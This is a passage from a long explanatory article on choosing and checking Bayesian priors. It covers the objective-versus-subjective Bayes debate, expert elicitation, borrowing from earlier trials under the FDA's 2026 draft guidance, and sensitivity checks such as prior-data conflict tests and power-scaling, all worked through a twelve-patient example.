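Sprenger's 2017 article describes a dispute that a conventional prior failed to settle. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed them with a default prior that goes back to Jeffreys. Bem and two colleagues objected that this prior gave a 6 per cent chance to effects larger than ten standard deviations, although effects in psychology are usually a fraction of one. They chose a narrower prior with 90 per cent of its probability between −0.5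 and 0.5. For the first experiment, the odds in favour of an effect were 1.6 to 1 under the default prior and 4.9 to 1 under the narrower one. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied with a survey of published studies in which large effects were as common as small ones. Both sides ended up arguing about how large psychological effects are, a question that evidence, unlike a convention, can help to answer.

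A convention is most useful when the people involved do not trust each other's judgement. Berger worked on a study of car fuel efficiency related to government regulation, and the industry needed its analysis to look as objective as possible. The study used default priors for the most politically contentious parameters. Sprenger accepts that fixed procedures have merits in politicised or bias-prone research, but warns that they encourage mindless analysis, as the automatic use of significance tests has done.

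### The dispute over the word

Berger defends the name "objective Bayes" on practical grounds. He agrees that no data analysis is truly objective, since choices about the model usually affect the answer more than the prior does. But he argues that scientists and regulators look to statistics for objective validation, and that no other name, such as "default" or "noninformative", carries the same weight with them. He also thinks most users of statistics will never be sophisticated Bayesians, and that requiring their personal opinions would put many of them off Bayesian analysis.

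Goldstein sees this as an argument against the name "objective Bayes". Users like the name because they expect conclusions that would compel any rational person, and a formula for the prior cannot guarantee such conclusions. Goldstein compares using the label to advertising a nonexistent money-back guarantee because the phrase appeals to customers. Goldstein would call the approach "formal Bayes", or "frequentist Bayes" when its main attraction is good coverage.

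Kadane also complains that analysts who claim objectivity seek readers' consent without giving reasons, whereas those who admit that a prior is personal have to persuade readers that it is reasonable. Berger answers that readers can seldom check how an expert arrived at a subjective prior and usually have to trust it, but can quickly recognise a well-studied default. Both have a point, and in either case readers are best protected by knowing what the prior was and where it came from. Kadane proposed replacing "objective" with "interpersonal", which Berger liked but did not expect to catch on. Kass preferred "reference" or "pragmatic".

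In *Science, subjectivity and software* (2006), Tony O'Hagan called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", but granted that weakly informative priors are essential in practice as long as nobody overstates their role. Berger retorted that objective Bayesians are the only true subjectivists, because they refuse to use subjectivism to excuse careless priors. *Jim Berger on Jim Berger* (2011) explains that some people learn that true subjective priors are safe and wrongly assume that any proper prior must be safe too, while objective Bayesians work hard to find priors that behave well when there is little information.

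In a 2017 article, Gelman and Christian Hennig recommended that statisticians stop arguing about objectivity and subjectivity. They suggested replacing "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. Gelman had already argued, in *Against overly restrictive definitions*, that science always involves human choices about questions that have an objective reality, and that priors are no more subjective than the standard models in frequentist textbooks. A prior based on public records of earlier patients could do well on Gelman and Hennig's criteria even if no formula produced it.

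Following the philosophers Helen Longino and Heather Douglas, Sprenger redefines objectivity, calling a method objective if it opens its assumptions to effective criticism and a result objective if it holds up under independent assumptions. By the first standard, an openly stated personal prior can be more objective than an unexplained default prior, as the argument over Bem's experiments suggests.

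Goldstein would call a conclusion objective only if it hardly changes from one reasonable prior to another. The estimate after 300 recoveries among 1,200 patients would qualify, because the four priors nearly agree on it, but the estimate after 3 recoveries among 12 would not. Whatever the uniform or the Jeffreys prior is called, someone who has good evidence about similar treatments need not accept the estimate it produces from those 12 patients.

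## Priors taken from expert judgement and earlier studies

Someone who knows about similar treatments can put that knowledge into the prior, either by stating a judgement or by reusing data from earlier trials. De Finetti and Savage required only that the person's probabilities be coherent, meaning that nobody could use them to arrange a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. Suppose a doctor gives a 60 per cent probability that the next patient will recover and 60 per cent that the same patient will not. The doctor should then consider £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient recovers, and for another that pays £100 if the patient does not. Together the tickets cost £120 and pay £100 whatever happens. Savage derived the same rules of probability from axioms about consistent choices between actions. All four priors for the twelve patients are coherent, so on this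 view none of them is irrational in itself.

De Finetti also explained what a personal belief about a recovery rate could mean, given that nobody ever observes θ. Outcomes are exchangeable for a person who considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. The FDA offers a practical test, which is that seeing the results without the patients' names would not help anyone guess which result belongs to whom. De Finetti proved that if a person judges an unlimited series of patients exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence with s recoveries among n patients must have the form

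∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) p(θ) dθ

for some distribution p(θ). This is the likelihood averaged over a prior. A doctor who talks only about patients, and never about parameters, therefore has a prior all the same. In this theorem θ is the share of patients who would recover in the long run, and p(θ) is the doctor's opinion about that share.

The series has to be unlimited. If someone shuffles one red and one black card, both orders are equally probable, but no prior on θ gives zero probability to both red-red and black-black. Exchangeability is also a judgement that can be wrong. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a molecule found in only some patients' tumours. Those patients should do better than the others, so nobody should treat the two groups' results as exchangeable.

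One might expect coherence to require Bayes' theorem for learning from data as well. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein points out that the usual proof covers only people who fix in advance a rule for changing their probabilities, based on nothing but the values they will observe. If their rule differs from Bayes' theorem, an opponent can arrange a sure loss. But by the end of a trial, a doctor may also have read new research or thought harder about the disease. Goldstein starts from a weaker principle: if you are sure that you will later prefer one small penalty to another, you should not prefer the opposite now. It follows that

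later probability = probability from Bayes' theorem + R,

where R is a correction that the person currently expects to be zero, whatever the data turn out to be. The posterior is then a forecast of what the person will believe, and it can miss.

### Problems with no obvious alternative

Goldstein argues that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important problems. One of his examples is software testing, where there are far more possible tests than a company can afford. Experienced testers know how programs tend to fail, but they cannot calculate what one successful test implies about thousands they have not run. Goldstein's group worked with the telecommunications company BT to build a network of probabilities linking causes of failure to types of test. A computer then used the testers' judgements to choose the tests. Eight tests chosen this way were more efficient than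 233 that the testing team had designed.

In another project, engineers had spent a year adjusting a computer model of an oil field with 650 wells until it matched past production. Software based on the group's methods started from scratch and found a match after 32 runs of four hours each. By the oil company's measure, this match was four times as good as the engineers'.

These results are impressive, although they come from the group itself and from a firm that worked with it. They show that expert knowledge becomes more useful inside a formal model, but they don't rule out that another method could have worked, because each case compared the model with people working largely by hand. The claim is most convincing when there are no data at all on some part of the problem, since a default prior would then become the answer.

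### Nine out of ten

Goldstein's best-known argument compares two experiments. Joan says she can taste whether milk or tea went into a cup first. Someone prepares ten cups, tossing a coin each time to decide the order, and Joan gets nine right. Harry says he can foresee the toss of a fair coin by extrasensory perception, and also gets nine out of ten. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the likelihood is 10p⁹(1 − p) for both. A rule that derives the prior from the model must therefore treat the two claims alike, yet Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan's result and not by Harry's.

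Some invented starting probabilities make the difference concrete. Pure guessing gives nine correct answers with probability 10/1,024, or 0.0098. For someone who is not guessing, take a uniform prior on p, which makes all eleven possible scores equally probable, at 0.0909 each. If g is the prior probability of guessing, then

p(guessing | 9 of 10) = 0.0098g / [0.0098g + 0.0909(1 − g)].

For Joan, a prior probability of guessing of g = 0.5 seems reasonable, and the result lowers it to 0.10. For Harry, g might be 0.999, and the result lowers it only to 0.99. The result multiplies the odds of a real ability by 9.3 in both cases, but Harry's odds started about a thousand times lower. If p is instead spread evenly between one half and 1, on the grounds that a real ability would not make anyone do worse than chance, the two probabilities change only to 0.05 and 0.98.

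The example proves that two people can analyse identical data with the same model and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the two claims, but not that 0.999 is the right number for Harry. Goldstein taught with the example for years before realising that some students found ESP perfectly plausible, and coherence gives no reason to correct them. The number 0.999 is persuasive because of the general evidence about ESP, which anyone can examine, rather than because a statistician holds the opinion.

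The example is also a test of an exact hypothesis, where priors have the most influence. Anyone who has already decided that Joan and Harry are not guessing would estimate p at 83 per cent for both.

More data would change even the sceptic's estimate. If Harry kept up the same success rate and reached 27 out of 30, the probability that he is guessing would fall to 0.10, the same as Joan's after ten cups. That would still not establish ESP, because he might be cheating or the coin might be biased. Goldstein therefore recommends giving these possibilities their own probabilities. If cheating or a flawed experiment starts out 99 times as probable as ESP and would produce the same scores, it remains 99 times as probable after 30 tosses, and the probability of ESP is about 1 per cent. Only a better-controlled experiment could raise it much further.

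### Asking experts

Eliciting a prior means turning an expert's knowledge into a distribution. Analysts usually ask for quantiles, because people find these easier to judge than the parameters of a curve. For a new treatment, the steps might be:

1. Ask the doctor for a recovery rate that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below.
2. Ask for two further values that split each half into equally probable parts.
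3. Find a curve that fits the three answers.
4. Show the doctor what the curve implies, such as the chance of a rate above 60 per cent, and revise it if the doctor disagrees.

If an expert puts the quartiles of the recovery rate at 20, 30 and 40 per cent, Beta(3, 7) fits well, since its quartiles are about 20, 29 and 39 per cent. This prior carries as much weight as data from ten patients, and after 3 recoveries in 12 patients it gives a posterior mean of 27 per cent.

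The most common error is to state too narrow a range. A prior's weight varies roughly with the inverse square of its width, so halving the width roughly quadruples the weight. If Beta(3, 7) matches the doctor's actual uncertainty, but the stated prior has the same mean and half the standard deviation, the prior sample size rises from 10 to 43. The prior's share of the estimate after twelve patients then rises from 45 to 78 per cent.

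Berger saw how hard it is to elicit priors from experts in a study of car fuel efficiency. The model had roughly 3,000 parameters, and for some of them there were effectively no data, so the team elicited priors from experts on a very large scale. The experts were engineers with a good knowledge of statistics, but they still needed extensive training. At first their priors were so narrow that different experts' priors virtually never overlapped. They were also confused about definitions, such as what a positive correlation means. Berger notes that the team at least avoided another common difficulty, getting a prior from an expert who has already seen the data.

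When two experts' priors do not overlap, at least one expert must be badly overconfident. This account is an advocate's recollection of one project, but Berger describes the tendency to underestimate uncertainty as almost universal. The study also supports part of Goldstein's case, because the team had no substitute for expert judgement where data were missing. Where data existed, the team used the experts' time to improve the model and gave the vast majority of parameters objective priors.

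Analysts who consult several experts have to combine their answers, and the method can matter as much as the answers. Suppose one expert holds the favourable prior, Beta(8, 2), and another the sceptical prior, Beta(2, 18). Averaging the two densities gives a prior with two peaks. Three recoveries in twelve are 22 times as probable under the sceptical prior, so that prior gets most of the weight in the posterior, and the posterior mean is 17 per cent. The geometric average of the densities instead gives Beta(5, 10) and a posterior mean of 30 per cent. That prior is centred on one third, a rate that both experts considered unlikely. The simple average seems better here because it keeps both opinions in the prior, and the data then determine how much weight each receives.

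Analysts can also give more weight to experts who have judged well before. Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers. In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi reported on 530 experts and 580 such questions. Weighting experts by their performance gave better predictions than weighting them equally, and the differences between experts were far too large to be due to chance. An analyst with suitable test questions therefore has some way to detect overconfidence before using a prior.

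Goldstein thinks a prior deserves the same work as a statistical model, which scientists build over several rounds, justifying their choices and looking for faults. He objects to treating priors as measurements that one can take simply by asking. He accepts simpler analyses for problems that are not important enough to merit this work.

He also favours asking experts for less. De Finetti based his theory on expected values rather than probabilities, so that people could state only as much as they felt able to. In Goldstein's version, called Bayes linear analysis, the expert provides only means, variances and covariances. If D is the observed share of recoveries, the new estimate of θ is

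E(θ) + [Cov(θ, D)/Var(D)] × [D − E(D)].

If a sceptic states a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the ratio in brackets is 0.375 with twelve patients. An observed share of 25 per cent then moves the estimate to 15.6 per cent, the same estimate the full Beta(2, 18) prior gives. The rest of the prior's shape, which the expert never described, does not affect this estimate, though it does affect the credible interval.

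### Priors that rule out only the absurd

Many analysts lack the time for a full elicitation but do not want to ignore what they know. They can use a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values and otherwise has little influence. In 2008 Gelman, Aleks Jakulin and colleagues proposed one for logistic regression. They first rescaled each numerical predictor to a standard deviation of 0.5, so that its coefficient describes the effect of going from a fairly low value to a fairly high one. They then gave each coefficient a Cauchy prior centred on zero with a scale of 2.5.

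The scale is based on general knowledge of how large effects usually are. A coefficient of 5 would raise a probability of 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent, and few predictors in medicine or social science have such a large effect. The Cauchy prior gives half its probability to values between −2.5 and 2.5, and 30 per cent to values beyond 5 in either direction. Because its tails are so heavy, strong data can still produce a large estimate. The prior helps most when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly, for example when every patient with a certain condition falls and nobody else does. Maximum likelihood then gives an infinite coefficient, while this prior keeps it finite.

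Whether a prior is weak depends on the data. For example, a normal prior on the log-odds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 puts 95 per cent of its probability on rates between 5 and 95 per cent. If none of twelve patients recovers, this prior gives a posterior median of about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under a uniform prior on the rate. The difference is modest, and the result is much better than the median of 1 in 6,000 that came from a standard deviation of 10. But if a valve works in all of 1,000 tests, the same prior gives a median failure rate of about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 1,400 under the uniform prior. The data cannot distinguish between small rates, so the low probability that the prior gives to rates below 5 per cent has a large effect.

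Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt argued in 2017 that one can often understand a prior only in the context of the likelihood. A strict subjectivist would object that a person's opinion about valves should not depend on how many tests somebody plans to run. The objection is fair when the prior is a person's actual opinion. A default prior is only a rough guess about what is absurd, so an analyst has to check that the data are strong enough to correct it.

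### Borrowing from earlier trials

Published results can also supply a prior, but turning them into one usually takes judgement. Lüdecke and colleagues needed a prior for the link between severe dementia and falls in hospital. They found studies in which dementia made falls two to three times as likely, and others with odds ratios of 1.89 and 3.89. They simplified this to an odds ratio of 3.5 for severe dementia and entered it as a log-odds of 1.25. Another analyst could have taken the midpoint of the two odds ratios on the log scale, which is 2.7.

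If the earlier data themselves are available, the analyst can use their likelihood and discount it. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review the main methods. The simplest is the power prior,

p(θ) ∝ L(θ | earlier data)^a₀ × p₀(θ),

where L is the likelihood of the earlier data, p₀ is a vague initial prior and a₀ is a number from 0 to 1. With a₀ = 1 the earlier patients count fully, and with a₀ = 0 they do not count at all. In between, n₀ earlier patients carry about the weight of a₀n₀ new ones.

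Suppose 40 of 100 patients recovered in an earlier trial and the initial prior p₀ is uniform. The power prior is then Beta(1 + 40a₀, 1 + 60a₀). If 3 of the twelve new patients recover, the posterior mean is 38.6 per cent with full borrowing, 35.3 per cent with a₀ = 0.2 and 28.6 per cent with no borrowing. Discarding four fifths of the earlier information lowers the estimate by only about three percentage points, because the remaining fifth still counts as 20 patients.

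The analyst can also treat a₀ as unknown and give it its own prior, so that the new data influence the amount of borrowing. Chen and colleagues warn that the power prior must then be rescaled to a total probability of 1 for every value of a₀, because otherwise a prior on a₀ that looks neutral may not be. Even with this correction, a small trial provides little information about a₀. The probability of 3 recoveries in 12 patients is 13.0 per cent if a₀ is 0.1 and 14.2 per cent if it is 1. These probabilities are so close that the result barely helps to distinguish light borrowing from full borrowing, and the answer depends mostly on the prior for a₀.

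A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior, with weight γ, and a vague one, with weight 1 − γ. Let Z_I and Z_V be the probabilities of the new data under the informative and the vague prior. The weight on the informative part becomes

γZ_I / [γZ_I + (1 − γ)Z_V].

In this example, the informative part of the mixture is the favourable prior, Beta(8, 2), with a weight of 80 per cent, and the vague part is the uniform prior. Three recoveries in twelve have a probability of 0.4 per cent under the favourable prior and 7.7 per cent under the uniform. The favourable part's weight therefore falls to 18 per cent, and the posterior mean is 32 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the favourable prior alone. The mixture borrows more from old results when new ones agree with them, so nine recoveries in twelve would have raised the weight to 89 per cent.

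Somebody still has to choose the starting weight. With three recoveries, the posterior mean is 30 per cent if the starting weight is 50 per cent and 39 per cent if it is 95 per cent. The width of the vague part matters too, for the same reason that it matters in tests of an exact hypothesis. Suppose earlier trials point to an average weight gain of 4 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and a new trial finds no gain, with a standard error of 1 kg. If the two parts start with equal weights and the vague part is centred on 4 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, the weight on the earlier trials falls to 12 per cent. If the vague part's standard deviation is 1,000 kg, the weight on the earlier trials rises to 93 per cent, because the vague part spreads its probability so thinly that almost any result counts against it. Making the vague part very wide for safety therefore removes the protection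 that the mixture was supposed to give.

These methods discount all earlier patients together, even though some may resemble the new patients more than others. The latent exchangeability prior, which Chen and colleagues also describe, estimates which earlier patients are comparable to the new ones. Analysts can also select earlier patients with similar characteristics before borrowing their data. But matching on age or severity does not correct for changes over time, such as doctors becoming better at giving the standard treatment.

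### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The FDA published its draft guidance in January 2026, as it had promised in an agreement with industry on drug review fees. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the guidance is mainly about justifying Bayesian designs, not just permitting them. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA had not issued a final version by early December 2026.

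A company that wants to borrow outside information for its main analysis should explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible and why the information is relevant. It should set the rules for choosing sources before it searches for them, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. The FDA prefers data on individual patients, which allow reviewers to check how similar the old and new patients are. It also wants the company to report how many patients' worth of information the prior adds, simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted the prior, and plan analyses with other reasonable priors. The FDA accepts that formally eliciting expert judgement may help a company decide how much to borrow, but advises companies to consult the agency first.

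Borrowed data contributed to the FDA's 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring gut infection. The main analysis of a late-stage trial used data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

The FDA notes that if a company planning a trial in children used adult results at full strength, those results would already meet the usual criteria for success before any child took part. The agency therefore often considers it more reasonable to discount the adult result by centring the prior on it and making the prior wider. It discusses power priors and mixtures among other ways to discount, without requiring any of them. A fixed power prior is simple, but it borrows the same amount from the earlier data even when the new results differ. A mixture borrows less when they differ, but the company must justify the weight it gives the earlier data. The FDA interprets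 that weight as the probability that the earlier data apply to the new patients.

Conventional trials almost always limit the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective to 2.5 per cent. Borrowing favourable results typically raises this chance. The draft allows a company and the FDA to agree on a different standard, such as a high posterior probability that the benefit exceeds some threshold. The agency also advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because a prior based on evidence of benefit gives a high probability that the drug works, so it is inconsistent to judge that prior as if the drug did nothing. This reasoning is logical if the earlier evidence is relevant, but if it is not, the extra false positives harm patients, which is presumably why the FDA still wants simulations of a drug with no effect.

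Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that companies broadly welcomed the FDA's draft guidance but wanted it to go further. The trade group PhRMA worried that the wording makes children's trials and rare diseases look like the preferred uses, with all others decided case by case. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization wanted clearer rules on when a trial must keep to the conventional limit on false positives, and feared that heavy documentation would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods at all.

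PhRMA also asked for lighter requirements for noninformative priors, arguing that they contain less information to justify. That request is reasonable for a large trial with a simple model. But in a small trial, or when estimating the variation between a few groups, such priors can determine the answer. The FDA also warns in its draft that they may put weight on values known to be unlikely.

The American Academy of Pediatrics was concerned instead that companies might treat all children alike. It suggested that adult data may be more relevant to patients aged 13 or over, or heavier than 40 kg, than to younger and smaller children. In de Finetti's terms, a teenager may be exchangeable with an adult when a toddler is not. Companies have to judge this themselves, whichever formula they use to discount the adult data.

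## Checking how much a conclusion rests on the prior

Whoever supplies the prior, readers of a small study need to know whether another reasonable prior would have changed its conclusion. A sensitivity analysis answers this by repeating the calculation under other priors and comparing the results. The following procedure adapts the steps that Depaoli and colleagues recommend:

1. Name the quantity that the decision depends on, and the value at which the decision would change.
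2. Before seeing the data, choose the main prior and write down the reasons for it.
3. At the same time, choose the alternatives, including priors that informed people with opposing views would accept.
4. Compute the quantity under the main prior.
5. Recompute it under each alternative, changing nothing else.
6. Report all the results, whether or not they agree.

Depaoli and colleagues let the researcher choose the alternative priors after fitting the model. Choosing them beforehand is safer because it stops the researcher from picking only priors that lead to the same conclusion.

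Suppose the doctors who treated the twelve patients will drop the treatment if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that its recovery rate is below 40 per cent. Under the uniform prior the posterior is Beta(4, 10), and the probability is the area under that curve to the left of 0.4. When both parameters are whole numbers, this area equals a binomial probability, here the chance of at least 4 successes in 13 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.4:

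P(θ < 0.4) = Σ C(13, j) 0.4^j 0.6^(13−j), summed from j = 4 to 13, = 0.83.

The same calculation for the other priors, with a computer's help for the fractions in the Jeffreys posterior, gives the following results.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Probability of a rate below 40%, before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.6% | 40% | 83% |
| Jeffreys | 26.9% | 44% | 86% |
| Favourable | 50.0% | 0.4% | 17% |
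| Sceptical | 15.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Three of the priors lead the doctors to drop the treatment, and the favourable one leads them to keep it. It also helps to report the probabilities before the trial. The sceptic was already almost certain that the rate was below 40 per cent, and the trial lowered that probability very slightly, so the 99.9 per cent comes from the prior and not from the twelve patients. For the person with the favourable prior, the same data multiplied the odds of a rate below 40 per cent by 55, but those odds started so low that such a rate is still improbable.

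Depaoli and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage by which each estimate changes, but they care most about whether the change is substantively important. The sceptic's posterior mean is 45 per cent lower than the one under the uniform prior, but both lead to the same decision. If a tiny change in the prior produces a very different result, Depaoli and colleagues advise checking the computer code first.

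### Simulating data from the prior

Analysts can check a prior before any data arrive by simulating the data it predicts. For the trial, they draw a recovery rate from the prior, simulate twelve patients with that rate, count the recoveries, and repeat this thousands of times. An expert then judges whether the simulated trials are believable. The guide *principled bayesian workflow* treats this as part of a cycle in which a model's surprising consequences prompt experts to recall knowledge they had not yet used.

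In 85 per cent of simulated trials, eight or more patients recover under the favourable prior and two or fewer under the sceptical prior. A doctor can judge whether either prediction is sensible without ever having thought about parameters. The Jeffreys prior looks odd by this standard, since in 32 per cent of its simulated trials either every patient recovers or none does.

Simulation is most useful in larger models, where priors that look reasonable one at a time can have implausible implications together. Suppose each coefficient in a logistic regression has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5. For a patient whose baseline risk is 50 per cent and who is one standard deviation from the average on a single predictor, the prior gives a 24 per cent chance that the predicted probability is below 5 or above 95 per cent. With ten such predictors, the uncertainties add up and the chance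 rises to 71 per cent, although few experts would accept that most patients' outcomes are nearly certain.

A prior can make unrealistic predictions and still have little effect on the conclusion. The Jeffreys prior predicts too many trials in which all or none of the patients recover, yet after 3 recoveries in 12 patients it gives almost the same answer as the uniform prior. *Against Arianism 3* (2019) describes a similar case from an experiment in which people at different levels of drunkenness pumped up a balloon that could burst. Tighter limits on the uniform priors made the simulated data much more reasonable, with an average of 10 pumps, but hardly changed the Bayes factor for an effect of alcohol. The search for an explanation then revealed that the model itself was faulty, because it did not allow for the balloon bursting.

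### Testing for conflict between prior and data

Once the data are in, the same simulated trials can show how surprising the real trial is. The statistician George Box proposed this use in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which divides a model into a predictive part for criticism and a posterior part for estimation. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, by Bailey and Box, likewise uses frequentist methods to criticise a model and Bayesian methods to estimate its parameters.

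With a beta prior, the probability of k recoveries among twelve patients is

m(k) = C(12, k) B(a + k, b + 12 − k) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the total area under θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). Box's check adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the one observed. Under the favourable prior, 3 recoveries have a probability of 0.4 per cent, and only 0, 1 and 2 recoveries are less probable. Together the four come to 0.006. This is a P-value, and a small one means that the data would be surprising if the prior and the model were right. The P-value is 0.15 for the sceptical prior, 0.38 for the Jeffreys and exactly 1 for the uniform, which makes all thirteen results equally probable.

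A low value could also mean that the model is wrong, for example because the patients influenced each other. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, therefore first check the model without the prior. They then apply Box's calculation only to a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameter. In this trial, that summary is the number of recoveries. They prove that the remaining details, such as the order in which patients recovered, are irrelevant to whether the prior fits.

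*Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022) shows why such checks matter in equipment testing. A system must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and it passes if the posterior probability that it does so exceeds 90 per cent. With a Beta(99, 1) prior, 17 successes in 20 trials give a probability of 99.8 per cent, and even 13 would be enough to pass. Box's check gives a P-value of 0.004 for 17 successes, so the programme's managers would know that the system had passed because of the prior rather than the test results.

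A large P-value is less informative than a small one, for several reasons. A very small sample can hardly ever produce a small P-value. If the trial had only two patients and neither recovered, the P-value for the favourable prior would still be 0.055. A prior can also agree with the data and still outweigh them, as the sceptical prior does with 63 per cent of the weight. And the check cannot detect a prior that is too wide. In the weight trial, where 100 patients gained 1.18 kg on average, the prior with a standard deviation of 60 kg has a P-value of 0.98, although it raised the Bayes factor for no effect to 14.7. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) makes the general point that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict with the data and still bias the analysis.

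Surprise can also be defined by how far the data move the posterior away from the prior. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, compare this movement with the movement expected in data simulated from the prior. Their test gives the same P-values as before for the favourable and sceptical priors, but not for the Jeffreys prior. If 7 of 14 patients recover, Evans and Moshonov's test gives 0.04, which by the usual standard indicates a conflict, because under the Jeffreys prior extreme results are the most probable and an even split is the least. Nott and colleagues' test gives 1, because an even split moves the posterior less than any other result. In large samples their test never finds a conflict with the Jeffreys prior, just as Evans and Moshonov's never finds one with a uniform prior on a proportion when the number of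 patients is fixed. If the doctors had instead planned to stop at the third recovery, Evans and Moshonov's formula would give the uniform prior a P-value of 0.25 for the same twelve patients.

The *bayprior* software described by Penn (2026) reports five such measures, but Penn points out that all five depend on the same distance between prior and data, so agreement among them adds little evidence. The software also approximates the prior and the likelihood as normal curves, which gives a P-value of about 0.0015 instead of 0.006 for the favourable prior. The conclusion is the same here, but it might differ in a case closer to the threshold.

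Evans and Moshonov also consider when a conflict can be ignored. They compare the peak of the posterior with the peak under a uniform prior, which equals the observed rate. For the favourable prior and a trial in which a quarter of n patients recover, the gap is 5/(n + 8), or 25 percentage points with 12 patients, 5 points with 92, and less than half a point with 1,200. The conflict therefore affects the estimate less as the trial grows, even though it becomes easier to detect, with the P-value falling to about 0.0001 at 1,200 patients.

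### Power-scaling

Refitting a large model under many priors can take days. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, developed a check that needs only one fit. They raise the prior to a power α and see how the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood. A power above 1 strengthens whichever of the two it applies to, and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, this simply divides the variance by α. For a beta prior,

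Beta(a, b) raised to the power α is proportional to Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1).

At α = 0.5 the favourable prior becomes Beta(4.5, 1.5), and at α = 2 it becomes Beta(15, 3). Its peak stays at 87.5 per cent, but it has less influence on the estimate at α = 0.5 and more at α = 2. After 3 recoveries and 9 failures, the posterior means are 7.5/18, or 42 per cent, and 18/30, or 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the original prior. Raising the likelihood to the power 2 has the same effect as observing every patient twice.

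Most models have no such formula, but the analyst usually has thousands of random draws from the posterior. Instead of drawing new ones, Kallioinen and colleagues give each existing draw θ a weight. The weight is the scaled posterior divided by the original one, and the likelihood cancels:

w(θ) = p(θ)^α p(y | θ) / [p(θ) p(y | θ)] = p(θ)^(α−1).

With α = 2 and the favourable prior, a draw at 60 per cent gets 11 times the weight of a draw at 40 per cent. The weighted average of the draws then estimates the new mean. If the analyst scales the likelihood instead, the weight is p(y | θ)^(α−1). If a few draws have very large weights, the averages become unreliable, so the method smooths the largest weights and warns the user if this fails.

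Next the analyst measures how far the posterior has moved. For the mean, a short calculation gives the rate of change at α = 1:

change in the mean per doubling of α = ln 2 × Cov(log p(θ), θ),

where the covariance is taken over the posterior draws. Under the favourable prior, this is 9.5 percentage points. To include changes in width and shape, Kallioinen and colleagues use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares the cumulative curves of two distributions, which show the probability below each value, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. They divide the distance by the change in log₂ α and treat a result of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, that threshold corresponds roughly to a shift in the mean of 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

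The table gives the posterior means for the twelve patients.

| Prior | Unscaled | Prior, α = 0.5 | Prior, α = 2 | Likelihood, α = 0.5 | Likelihood, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 31.3% | 26.9% |
| Jeffreys | 26.9% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 26.0% |
| Favourable | 50.0% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| Sceptical | 15.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 18.2% |

When scaling the likelihood moves the posterior but scaling the prior does not, the data dominate. When both move it in opposite directions, the prior and the data conflict. The favourable prior fits this pattern, with shifts of 0.8 to 1 standard deviation. So does the sceptical prior, with smaller shifts of 0.3 to 0.6, although its conflict test gave an unremarkable 0.15. When scaling the prior moves the posterior but scaling the likelihood has little effect, the data contain little information about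 that parameter compared with the prior.

In one example, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from thirteen measurements. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the results looked reasonable. But when they used power-scaling, the coefficient for wrist size stood out, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a centimetre of wrist corresponds to a larger difference in body fat. The shared prior was therefore narrow for the wrist coefficient, though it was wide for the others. After they rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and was no longer sensitive to the prior.

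In another example, they used six measurements to distinguish 100 genuine Swiss banknotes from 100 counterfeits. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and most were barely sensitive to the likelihood. The measurements separate the two groups perfectly, so the data put no upper limit on how strong the effects could be, and changing the prior would not have removed the sensitivity.

A prior that triggers a warning can also give worse predictions. In a model of crime in 47 US states, a Beta(3, 7) prior for the share of variation the model explains had a sensitivity of 0.17 and gave a posterior median of 0.42 for that share. A wider prior had a sensitivity of 0.02 and gave a median of 0.72, and the model predicted left-out states better with it.

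In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale the prior for the spread between groups but not the distribution of the groups, because scaling both would apply the change twice. Scaling the likelihood is like adding observations to each group, not adding groups, so it cannot show how much a fourth school would help.

### Why power-scaling cannot reveal the influence of a flat prior

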